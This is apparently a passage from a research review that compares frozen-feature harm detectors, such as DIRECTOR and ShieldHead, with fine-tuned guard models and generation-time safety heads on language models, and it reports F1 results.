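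DIRECTOR's model also predates the instruction tuning that modern chat models go through. Learning to refuse harmful requests probably makes harm easier to read from the activations. That training doesn't seem necessary, though, because Llorente-Saguer found a usable harm direction in base models, and the DSA gate worked on Zephyr. Fitting the same detector to one model before and after instruction tuning would measure how much the tuning contributes.

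The depth of the head may matter more. The frozen DIRECTOR had a single-layer head. On Llama 3.1 8B, increasing ShieldHead's head from one layer to five raised its average F1 from 76.5 to 81.1 on prompts and from 78.7 to 83.7 on replies. A deeper head might have recovered some of the performance the frozen DIRECTOR lost, without changing the language model.

The most convincing explanation is that DIRECTOR's task was harder. A detector classifies text that the network has already processed, whereas DIRECTOR's head has to score every possible next word before the network has processed any of them, and those scores then have to produce a safe reply. Arora and colleagues measured the safety of the replies, so their result is weak evidence about how well a frozen model would have worked for ordinary flagging.

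Krishna and colleagues' results show the same contrast within one framework, though on two different base models. A side network on frozen features flagged harm about as well as a fully fine-tuned guard. When a similar network had to change how the model wrote every answer, it achieved about half the safety gain of ordinary fine-tuning for roughly the same loss in general performance. Training copies of the last two layers closed most of that gap.
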